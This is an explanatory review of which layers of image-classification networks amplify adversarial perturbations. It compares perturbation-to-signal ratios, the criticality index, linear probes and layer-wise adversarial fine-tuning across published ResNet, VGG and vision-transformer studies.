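# Which layers of a vision network are most susceptible to adversarial perturbation, and does fine-tuning only those layers improve robustness?

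## What does it mean to call a layer susceptible?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input image, often too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses so that a vision network misclassifies the image. A vision network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it, and some layers may contribute more to the weakness than others. Researchers have looked for such layers partly to understand where the error begins, and partly in the hope of repairing the network with little computation by further training only a few weak layers. Some groups point to the layers nearest the image and others to layers near the output, but much of the disagreement is verbal, because papers use "susceptible" to mean different properties.

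### Layers and blocks

A network with n layers is a composition of functions,

F(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₁(x) …)),

where x is the image, f₁ is the first layer and fₙ is the last, whose output is one score per class. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, write Fᵢ(x) for the output after the first i layers. A perturbation δ added to the image changes every one of these outputs, and the change at layer i depends on everything the layers before it did to δ. That is the basic difficulty in assigning the weakness to any single layer. Layers near the image are "early" and layers near the output are "late".

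Much of the work on convolutional networks uses residual networks, or ResNets, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. A ResNet groups these layers into blocks. The layers in a block compute G(z) from the block's input z, and the block outputs G(z) + z. A "shortcut connection" carries z to the addition and needs no extra parameters. In ResNet-18, G consists of two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters; ResNet-50 uses a three-layer "bottleneck" block. The blocks form four stages. According to *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), the stages progressively halve the height and width of the maps while doubling the number of channels, and a final fully connected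 layer turns the result into class scores. Early stages respond to edges and other local patterns, while late stages respond to whole objects or large parts of them.

What counts as one layer is partly a matter of convention. A ResNet has shortcuts, so its layers don't form a simple chain, and Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that their numbering of the shortcut layers is somewhat arbitrary. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, mostly worked with larger units. They divided ResNets and the older VGG networks, which have no shortcuts, into six modules at the points where the feature maps shrink. An "early layer" may therefore be a single convolution in one experiment and a module of several convolutions in another.

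Unlike a ResNet, a vision transformer first cuts an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, and uses one convolutional layer to turn each patch into a vector (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*). A 224 × 224 image with P = 16 yields 196 patches. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with two parts. In the attention part, every patch's vector receives a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the patches. In the feed-forward part, a small network processes each vector separately. Both parts add their result to their input, much as a ResNet block does. The common ViT-B has 12 such blocks and ViT-L has 24. Because the vectors keep the same length throughout, the network isn't divided into stages, and "layer" usually means a whole block.

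### The attacker's problem

An attacker who knows the network's weights looks for the permitted change that does the most harm. The measure of harm is the loss L, the same number that training tries to lower, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Writing x₀ for the clean image, the problem is to

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The l-infinity norm on the right is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and the budget ε is the limit on that change. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

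No formula gives the maximum directly, so attackers climb towards it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name survives although the attack goes up the loss). One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The sign function discards the steepness, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full step size α. Clipping then returns any value outside the permitted interval around x₀ to the nearest limit. Suppose a pixel value was 100 in the clean image, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the attack starts from a random point where this value is 105. If the gradient is positive each time, the value goes to 107, then to 108 instead of 109, and stays there. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and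 weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

PGD may stop at a local maximum of the loss, so its result could depend on where it starts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. This empirical result does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation.

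PGD is strong enough against a network with no defence. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The attack budget was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). Clean accuracy was 93.8% for ResNet-164 and 98.9% for the transformer ViT-B-16. On 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly, PGD reduced the accuracy of both to 0.0%.

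Defended networks need a more careful test, because a poor choice of step size in PGD makes a defence look better than it is. Some networks also have gradients that steer the attack in the wrong direction without making the network any safer, which is called gradient masking. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack to deal with both problems, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with nothing to tune: two versions of PGD that maximise different losses, an optimisation-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination matters because two attacks may each succeed on a different half of the images. Robust accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under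 PGD alone. Gopal and colleagues measured 56.35% under PGD-10 for a ResNet-50 that they had trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and 46.22% for the same kind of network under AutoAttack, both at a budget of 0.03.

### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues state as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights,

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

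The inner maximisation finds attacked versions of the images, and the outer minimisation trains the network on them. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this update under smoothness conditions that real networks do not quite meet, and the authors relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily. Their wide ResNet, trained this way on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 at 8/255, reached a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after natural training (on unattacked images only).

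Experiments on single layers combine adversarial training with fine-tuning, freezing and reinitialising. Fine-tuning continues training a network from its existing weights. Freezing a layer holds its weights fixed while others change. Reinitialising a layer replaces its weights with fresh starting values, erasing what it had learned. For example, an experimenter can freeze the early layers of a naturally trained network, reinitialise the late ones and train those on attacked images. The result indicates how much robustness the late layers can supply when the early ones offer none.

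Bakiskan and colleagues found that reinitialising and retraining part of a network changes its accuracy and loss even when the retraining is of the same type as the original training. They therefore retrained each part once naturally and once adversarially, and reported the difference between the two results. They also let the normalisation layers in the otherwise frozen part keep updating their running averages, because attacked images produce different statistics from clean ones and training would have suffered with fixed averages.

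### Three properties under one name

In one use, a susceptible layer is one that enlarges a perturbation, so that an attack changes the layer's output much more than its input and passes the larger change on to later layers. Gopal and colleagues measure this with a ratio, the criticality index, and call the layers with the highest values critical. This is a property of the network as it stands, so a researcher can measure it without retraining, by passing a clean image and an attacked one through the network and comparing the outputs.

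Enlargement alone does not show that a layer causes the misclassification, since a later layer might shrink the change again. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, describe a related problem with an earlier framework. It counts a layer as perfectly robust whenever the layer keeps all inputs distinct, because later layers could in principle undo any bad representation. Only layers that reduce the number of dimensions can then count as less than perfectly robust. The intermediate outputs of convolutional networks are generally much larger than the image, so the framework provided no information about individual layers. To fix this, Wang and Cullina add a random projection to a smaller space after the layer under study.

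Siddiqui and Breuel instead call layers susceptible if the network stays fragile unless those layers are adversarially trained. Testing this requires changing how the network is trained, not just comparing outputs within a single network. They retrained parts of VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 at 8/255 and tested them with PGD-200. Adversarially retraining only the late modules, on top of naturally trained early ones, did not make the networks robust, but they were robust when the early modules had also been adversarially trained.

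A layer can also be called susceptible if it overfits during adversarial training. In robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute this mostly to the optimisation of the later part of the network. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) supports this by showing that resetting weights in the later layers during training narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, whereas resetting early ones often lowered robust accuracy on test images.

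The distinction matters in practice because a layer that must go through adversarial training needs more of it, while a layer that overfits needs less, or needs some restraint on its updates. Which layers overfit also depends on the training method. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues call the early layers "more susceptible" under training with single-step attacks, which can leave a network badly distorted and vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

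A layer can have one of these properties without another. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, layers 34, 41 and 48 rank highest in Gopal and colleagues' ranking by criticality index, but Siddiqui and Breuel found that adversarially retraining only the late part of a naturally trained ResNet does not make it robust. The networks also had different training histories, since Gopal and colleagues computed their ranking after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training.

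Robustness to changes in a layer's weights is another separate property. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer reset whole layers of trained networks in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) and found that some layers tolerate this far better than others. A layer that tolerates being reset may still pass on an adversarial change to its input.

### What a cheap repair would be worth

Adversarial training takes much more computation than natural training. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, counts one forward and one backward pass per batch for natural training and eleven of each for training with PGD-10. Adversarial training also still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models, reports clean accuracies of 82% to 94% on CIFAR-10 for networks with robust accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. By comparison, the undefended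 transformer ViT-L-16 had a clean accuracy of 99.1% in Mahmood and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust models have clean accuracies of 50% to 84% and robust accuracies of 26% to 64% at the smaller budget of 4/255.

If the weakness lay in a few layers, one could train only those on attacked images and preserve most of what the network had learned from clean ones. Gopal and colleagues changed only 3.4% of a ResNet-50's weights in their fine-tuning stage. This saves less computation than one might expect, because each attack still has to run through the whole network, and they estimate that their training objective takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training. The more important potential benefits are less overfitting and a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

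Researchers are still pursuing the idea, now with units smaller than layers. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) selects 5% of the individual weights of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Selections made with four different attacks, including AutoAttack, shared between 82.82% and 92.42% of their weights, while random selections would share about 5%. The choice of weights therefore depends little on the attack, which is encouraging for targeted training, but the overlap doesn't show whether training so few weights makes a network robust.

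## How is the growth of a perturbation measured from layer to layer?

Comparing a network's clean and attacked outputs layer by layer requires a common scale. An early layer may produce tens of thousands of small numbers and the last layer ten large ones, so the raw distance between clean and attacked outputs is of little use for finding which layer is responsible for the damage. The two main measures divide that distance by different quantities, and they can lead to different conclusions about which layer of the same network is responsible.

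### Dividing by the clean signal

Bakiskan and colleagues divide the change in a layer's output by the size of the clean output. With Fᵢ(x) again standing for the output after the first i layers, their perturbation-to-signal ratio is

PSRᵢ = ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x + δ)‖ₚ / ‖Fᵢ(x)‖ₚ.

The subscript p specifies the norm, the rule that reduces many numbers to one length. The plots use p = 2, which is Euclidean length. A ratio of 0.1 means that the attack has changed the output by a tenth of its length, and a ratio of 1 means that the change is as large as the output itself. The numerator and denominator cover the same units, so the number of units cancels.

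They compute the ratio separately for each image, which gives a distribution at every layer. They plot the means in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which equal steps represent multiplication by the same factor. They call the norm only an approximate measure of the perturbation's remaining power. One reason for caution is that the norm measures the size of the change but ignores its direction.

### Feature weakness and the criticality index

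Gopal and colleagues leave the clean signal out and divide by the number of values in the layer's output, Nᵢ. Their feature weakness is

W(Fᵢ) = (1/Nᵢ) · average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂ ].

This is the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause at layer i, averaged over images. To separate the part due to layer i from what the earlier layers did, they divide by the weakness one layer earlier, and the result is the criticality index:

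Cᵢ = W(Fᵢ) / W(Fᵢ₋₁), with C₁ = W(F₁) for the first layer.

An index of 2 means that the weakness doubles at that layer, and an index of 0.5 that it halves. Multiplying the indices gives back the weakness, because all the intermediate terms cancel:

C₁ · C₂ · … · Cᵢ = W(F₁) · [W(F₂)/W(F₁)] · … · [W(Fᵢ)/W(Fᵢ₋₁)] = W(Fᵢ).

Gopal and colleagues present this as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because any sequence of positive numbers has the same property, whether or not it measures vulnerability.

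Strictly, the definition requires a separate attack on every layer, but Gopal and colleagues run one untargeted PGD attack on the network's output and use the resulting perturbation for all layers. They then compute every layer's index from two forward passes, one clean and one attacked. For DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, this took 2.64 seconds with 10 images and 3.15 seconds with 100, compared with 67 seconds for an epoch of adversarial training. Both batches gave the same top four layers (39, 14, 1 and 3) and differed only in the fifth. In more than 1,000 repetitions per network with randomly chosen images, the top five changed in less than 5% of cases, usually by one layer.

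Such stability shows that the sample is large enough, but not that the shortcut finds the worst case. The attack on the output is only one of the permitted perturbations, so it can underestimate the weakness at any layer but never overestimate it. Each index is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low. If the error is larger in early layers, whose outputs the attack does not target directly, the shortcut will tend to raise the indices of the layers that follow. One advantage of the shortcut is that it follows a single attack through the whole network, whereas the exact worst cases at two neighbouring layers may come from different perturbations.

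Gopal and colleagues also try to justify the weakness as an approximation to curvature, which here means how quickly the gradient of the squared feature change grows between the clean image and the attacked one. The exact expression contains the derivative of the layer's output with respect to the image, which takes a lot of computation, so they assume it is uniform and drop it. This step is rough because, if all the entries of the derivative were equal, positive and negative changes in the output would cancel in the product, while in the weakness they add up. Gopal and colleagues expect the weakness to be less precise in networks that mix several types of layer, such as vision transformers.

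### A worked example

For example, a three-layer network might have weaknesses of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, and clean outputs that average 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 when measured by the same norm and divided by the same layer sizes. For simplicity, the ratios below divide one average by the other instead of averaging the ratios for individual images.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weakness | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
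| Criticality index | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Average clean signal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Growth of the ratio | – | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The criticality indices multiply to 0.02 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 0.06, which is the weakness of the last layer. Layer 2 has the largest index, so by this measure it contributes most to the perturbation's growth. But the perturbation-to-signal ratio halves at layer 2, to 0.05, because the layer enlarges the perturbation 2.5 times and the clean signal five times. The ratio then rises to 0.12 at layer 3, which enlarges the perturbation by only a fifth but halves the signal.

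The growth of the ratio equals the criticality index divided by the growth of the clean signal (2.5/5 = 0.5 for layer 2 and 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 for layer 3). The two measures are equal only when the clean signal stays the same size from one layer to the next.

### Moving the blame without changing the network

A fair measure of a layer's vulnerability should not change when someone rewrites the network in an equivalent form, but the criticality index does. Suppose an engineer multiplies the output of layer 1 by 5 and divides the weights of layer 2 by 5. The usual activation function, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the two changes cancel and the network gives exactly the same class scores as before for every image, clean or attacked. The weakness at layer 1 still rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the three indices become 0.10, 0.5 and 1.2. Layer 2 now appears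 to halve the perturbation, and layer 3 ranks highest. The perturbation-to-signal ratios stay at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.12, because the clean signal at layer 1 grows by the same factor as the perturbation.

The ratio can also mislead. In many convolutional networks, a normalisation layer follows each convolution and subtracts the mean of every channel. Adding a constant to a channel before that layer changes nothing downstream, but it increases the length of the clean output and so lowers the ratio. Both measures therefore depend on arbitrary choices, although rescaling alone does not change the ratio.

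Layer size also distorts the index. If every unit in a layer of N units changes by the same amount e, the Euclidean length of the change is e√N. Dividing by N leaves e/√N, so larger layers appear more robust than smaller ones with the same error per unit. When the number of units halves from one layer to the next, as it does at the start of each new ResNet stage, the index rises by a factor of √2 even if the error per unit stays the same. The effect is larger in a ResNet-50, where the third convolution in each block quadruples the number of channels and the next block cuts it to a quarter. At equal error per unit, the index would be 0.5 for the widening layer and 2 for the narrowing one. Dividing by √N instead of N would remove the distortion.

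The size effect could also explain a result that Gopal and colleagues attribute to architecture. They found similar layer rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. For VGG-19, the top five layers were 9, 11, 5, 3 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and 8, 13, 5, 3 and 1 on CIFAR-100. They infer that the architecture predisposes some layers to learn fragile features. But the images in both datasets are 32 × 32 pixels, so nearly all the layers have the same size in both cases, and a distortion due to size would appear in both rankings.

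Unlike the later indices, the first layer's index is not a ratio. It has the units of the layer's output and roughly doubles when the attack budget doubles, while the later indices may hardly change. It is also on a different scale. The first layer of VGG-19 turns a CIFAR image into 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 values, whose square root is 256. For this layer to reach an index of 1, its units would have to change by about 256 each when pixels change by at most 0.03. It is hard to see how the printed formula could put layer 1 among the top five. Perhaps the numbering starts from zero, or the code treats the first layer differently.

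Some of these faults are easy to repair. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a closely related index to detect attacked images. They square the length of the change before dividing it by the layer's size,

dₖ = ‖Fₖ(x + δ) − Fₖ(x)‖₂² / Nₖ,

and define the amplification between neighbouring layers as dₖ₊₁/dₖ, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Equal error per unit now gives an amplification of 1 whatever the widths. They count the image itself as layer 0, so the first layer gets a proper ratio too. Finally, they compare each amplification with what harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) produce at the same place. Rescaling a layer changes the harmless amplification by about the same factor, so this comparison largely survives the test that the criticality index fails. A ranking by raw amplification does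 not.

Even a sound index would describe a network only at the time it was computed. Gopal and colleagues recompute theirs every ten epochs because their method trains the highest-ranked layers to lower it. In the ResNet-50, the top three layers were 34, 41 and 48 at epoch 70; 48, 3 and 36 at epoch 80; and 36, 2 and 40 at epoch 90.

### How perturbations grow in trained networks

In 2022, Bakiskan and colleagues compared naturally and adversarially trained versions of a small ResNet (11.2 million parameters) and a VGG network (14.7 million) on CIFAR-10. They used PGD-10 for adversarial training and PGD-100 for testing, both with a budget of 8/255. In the naturally trained network, the perturbation grew strongly relative to the signal through the layers, and adversarial training limited this growth. The gap between the two widened faster in the early layers than in the later ones. They ran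 each experiment only once, so they give no error bars, and the result is better evidence of where the two kinds of training begin to differ than of which single layer is weakest.

An earlier study, *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), gives figures for individual layers. They computed nearly the same ratio for each channel, using sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean lengths, and averaged it over the channels they found most sensitive. They used PGD-10 to attack two versions of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The naturally trained version had a clean accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 0.1% at 8/255. The version trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had a clean accuracy of 85.1% and a robust accuracy of 37.2%. The ratios in the last four convolutional layers, before the ReLU,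 were as follows.

| Training and attack budget | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 1/255 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Natural, 8/255 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

In the naturally trained network, changing each pixel value by a single colour level is enough to make the perturbation as large as the signal by layer 13. Adversarial training cuts the ratio of perturbation to signal at that layer to about a tenth at 1/255 and to about a third at 8/255. It also reverses the trend at layer 13, which shrinks the relative perturbation it receives from layer 12.

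The table also shows that growth depends on the budget. Between layers 10 and 13 of the naturally trained network, the ratio grows 2.3-fold at 1/255 but only 1.6-fold at 8/255. A perturbation that already exceeds the signal has less room to grow, so a strong attack can make late layers look less harmful than a weak one does. A ranking of layers should therefore include the budget used, and comparing rankings at several budgets would be better.

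The point within the layer where the ratio is measured matters even more. At a budget of 8/255, the ratio at layer 10 of the naturally trained network was 1.18 before the ReLU and 9.96 after it. This is probably because the ReLU sets many values to zero, which leaves some channels with almost no signal on a clean image. Dividing by a signal near zero gives a huge ratio even for a modest change, and a few such channels can dominate an average. After the ReLU at layer 12, the ratio was 20.60 at 2/255 and 20.59 at 8/255, and it was lower at most of the budgets in between.

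Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the channels that change most are responsible for the errors. They multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels in the naturally trained VGG-16 by a factor below 1 and, in a comparison network, did the same to an equal number of other channels. At a factor of 0.95, damping the sensitive channels gave better robust accuracy at a similar clean accuracy. At about 0.7, clean accuracy collapsed, whereas the comparison network could still classify images. The sensitive channels therefore carry much of the information the network needs to classify clean images, so silencing them is not a workable defense.

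Random noise grows differently from an adversarial perturbation. In the naturally trained VGG-16, the ratio for Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again, while under PGD it rose layer by layer. Measuring growth with noise could therefore single out the wrong layers, although it would take less computation than running an attack.

### What the first filters do

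*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) locates the amplification in the first two layers, but on different evidence, the size of the filter weights. It examines a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 (a ResNet with more channels per layer) after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets of up to 12/255. A filter computes a weighted sum w · z of a patch z of its input. If an attack changes the patch by Δ, the sum changes by w · Δ, which is at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δ‖ in magnitude. The filter's norm therefore limits how much it can amplify a change. The average norm was much larger in the first two layers than in the others, and the paper concludes that these layers are primarily responsible for passing perturbations on.

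The evidence does not support that conclusion. A ceiling shows how much a filter could amplify the worst possible change, but the filter may amplify an actual perturbation far less. In the ResNet-18, the largest filter norm in each of the first two layers rose steadily with the training budget, yet the networks became more robust. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 7.7% after training at 1/255 and 52.5% after training at 12/255. If large early filters caused the weakness, robustness should have fallen. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already challenged the link between norms and vulnerability. It also points out that the norm of a filter's weights, arranged as a matrix, differs from the true norm of the convolution.

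A network can have large weights and still be robust, as in the one Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on handwritten digits. Only three filters in its first layer were non-zero, and these acted as thresholds. Such a filter outputs nothing until its input passes a certain level, so it can remove a small change to a dark pixel and still respond strongly to a bright one. This works less well for photographs because they contain many intermediate shades.

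The 2022 paper has a second argument for the first two layers. Rounding the first layer's output in the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0% under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255 computed on the network without rounding. The gain disappeared when the attack took the rounding into account, with accuracy at 48.7%. The version trained at 2/255 kept a small part of its gain, with 20.8% accuracy compared with 19.4% without rounding.

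### Large jumps near the output

Measured by absolute distance, a perturbation often grows most near the network's output. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, followed perturbations block by block through five convolutional networks, including ResNet V2-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-201. They used 1,000 training images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and built the attacks on a separate ResNet-18. They enlarged each perturbation until a chosen classifier failed or the attack reached its step limit, rather than using a fixed perturbation budget. In all five networks, the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked outputs, divided by the number of values, stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final fully connected layer.

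Part of that jump comes from the division. The last layer of ResNet V2-50 turns 2,048 values into 200 class scores, which raises the measure by a factor of √(2,048/200), or 3.2, even if the error per unit stays the same. The cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two outputs, rose or fluctuated through the convolutional layers and then fell to nearly zero at the last layer of every network except ResNet V2-50. The same perturbation can therefore appear to grow sharply or shrink at the same layer, depending on the measure.

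Yoon and colleagues also placed a denoising network in front of the classifiers. For their strongest single-step attack, it reduced the mean squared difference between the attacked and clean images from 13.4 to 7.4, but the distance at the last layer of DenseNet-201 and two other networks hardly shrank. The denoiser may have removed mostly parts of the perturbation that later layers would not have amplified.

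Yun and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack (another gradient-based method) at 8/255. On average, at least one amplification exceeded its harmless reference in 87.5% of cases under attack, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes. The largest amplification made up 70.2% of the sum over all layers. Growth is therefore concentrated in a few places, which supports the search for weak layers.

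Some growth can be expected, however, even where no layer is at fault. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that a convolutional layer with random weights is unlikely to shrink any given change in its input by much. If layer l has dₗ channels, it multiplies the squared length of the change by at least 0.1c² · dₗ/dₗ₋₁, where c is a constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − |G|e^(−0.005dₗ), where |G| is the number of positions in the map. The layers must be very wide for this bound to be useful. With 512 channels and 16 positions, as in the last stage of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is negative and gives no guarantee. Still, the result is a reason to compare a layer's amplification with a baseline before calling the layer weak, as Yun and colleagues do with harmless changes.

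The step with the largest raw amplification varied with the dataset in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, it was most often the step to the class scores in all four networks. On CIFAR-100, it was the step into the last convolutional stage. On ImageNet, it was the step into the last stage for the two ResNets and the first stage for the two VGG networks. These locations are less certain than the concentration itself because raw amplification depends on how each network scales its layers. They still suggest that architecture alone does not determine which layer amplifies most, since VGG-11 had its largest jump at the output on CIFAR-10 but in the first stage on ImageNet.

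## Do hidden layers lose the correct class, or only the output?

A layer can be susceptible, in the sense that it enlarges a perturbation, and still preserve information about the correct class. The perturbation-to-signal ratio of Bakiskan and colleagues measures how far an attack moves a layer's output, but not whether a classifier attached to that layer could still recognise the image. Maps of hidden features suggest that the damage starts early, but classifiers attached to hidden layers suggest that information about the class survives almost to the end of the network.

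### Maps of clean and attacked features

In 2021, Siddiqui and Breuel compared the features of clean and attacked images in a ResNet-50. Each feature vector held the values of all channels at one position. They drew 100 vectors at random from each of 1,000 images after each of the network's four stages and reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. In the naturally trained network, the clean and attacked vectors already had different distributions after the first stage. After the fourth stage they hardly overlapped, even for vectors that probably came from the background. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with three reduction methods (t-SNE, UMAP and TriMap).

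Adversarial training brought the two distributions close together, and many of their individual peaks lined up. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on a naturally trained network create features that clean images never produce, while successful attacks on an adversarially trained network replace ordinary features of one class with those of another. If so, a detector that looks for unusual features would work only on the naturally trained network.

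Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used such maps to score each layer. A clean image and its attacked version count as overlapping if they lie closer together on the map than the clean image does to the nearest clean image of a different class. The score is the share of pairs that overlap. They tested a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a 100-step variant of PGD at 8/255. The score was close to 1 in the first layers and almost 0 through most of the last third of the network. In a second network, designed by evolutionary search, the score dropped at one convolution, recovered to nearly 1 and fell to 0 before the output. They used one trained network of each design, and their attempts to reproduce the WideResNet result by retraining failed.

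The two studies compared different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel looked at vectors from single positions, where a faint pattern that the attack adds everywhere could shift the whole distribution. Valentim and colleagues compared whole images, and an attacked image can carry such a pattern and still be closer to its own original than to any image of another class.

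Neither kind of map can show that the class is lost. t-SNE keeps each point's close neighbours roughly the same as in the original space but distorts larger distances, so the width of a gap between two clusters is not a reliable measure of how far apart they are. Even an undistorted map could not show whether the class is lost. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, with clean cats at (0, 0) and clean dogs at (0, 10), and an attack adds 20 to the first number. The attacked images form groups of their own, and the overlap score is 0 because every image has moved 20 while the nearest image of the other class was only 10 away. The second number still separates cats from dogs perfectly. Support for Siddiqui and Breuel's statement that attacked features "do not permit consistent classification by subsequent layers" would therefore have to come from their retraining experiments.

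### Reading the class from a hidden layer

A more direct test is to train a small classifier on a hidden layer's output and check whether it still recognises attacked images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, did this for every layer of a ResNet152 that had learned on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. With hₗ(x) for the output of layer l, the read-out classifier, also called a linear probe, computes

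zₗ = Wₗ hₗ(x) + bₗ,

which is one score per class. The network stays frozen, and only Wₗ and bₗ are trained, here for one epoch. Because the read-out can only add up weighted features, it succeeds only if the layer already represents the class in a fairly accessible form.

They then attacked 128 images at 8/255, with each attack designed to make the network's final output a particular wrong class. On clean images, the accuracy of the read-outs rose from layer to layer. The attack lowered this accuracy only slightly except in the last few layers, which were also the only layers where the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose. A 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same result. It used the same architecture and dataset, so it provides little evidence about whether the finding holds for other networks.

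In another experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the read-outs themselves, one at a time. The attacked read-out's accuracy fell to zero, but read-outs far from it were mostly unaffected. The layers formed roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and an attack on one group did not generally carry over to the others.

Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, also trained classifiers on hidden layers and attacked them with PGD. When they attacked the 17th convolutional layer of a naturally trained WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, the features changed throughout the network, more so in deeper layers, and the final output was wrong. They also ran 100-step attacks on single residual blocks in seven networks with published defences. To their surprise, attacks on an early block often changed the final classification too.

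The separation between layers is therefore not a general property of vision networks, and may depend on which features each read-out uses. A read-out uses the combination of features that best predicts the class from its own layer, and the later layers may use a different combination. An attack on the read-out will also affect the output if the two combinations overlap, but may have little effect on it otherwise. If this explanation is right, the ResNet152 experiments show a difference between classifiers more than a barrier between layers.

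### Attacking several read-outs at once

If an attack can mislead only one group of layers at a time, a vote among the layers should be hard to defeat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested this on the ResNet152 and on a ViT-B/16, with read-outs trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier that averaged the scores of all the read-outs lost its robust accuracy at a budget of around 3/255, about the same as the last layer alone. This gives little support to the idea that the layers fail independently, although one very confident read-out can dominate an average, so the attack may not have misled them all.

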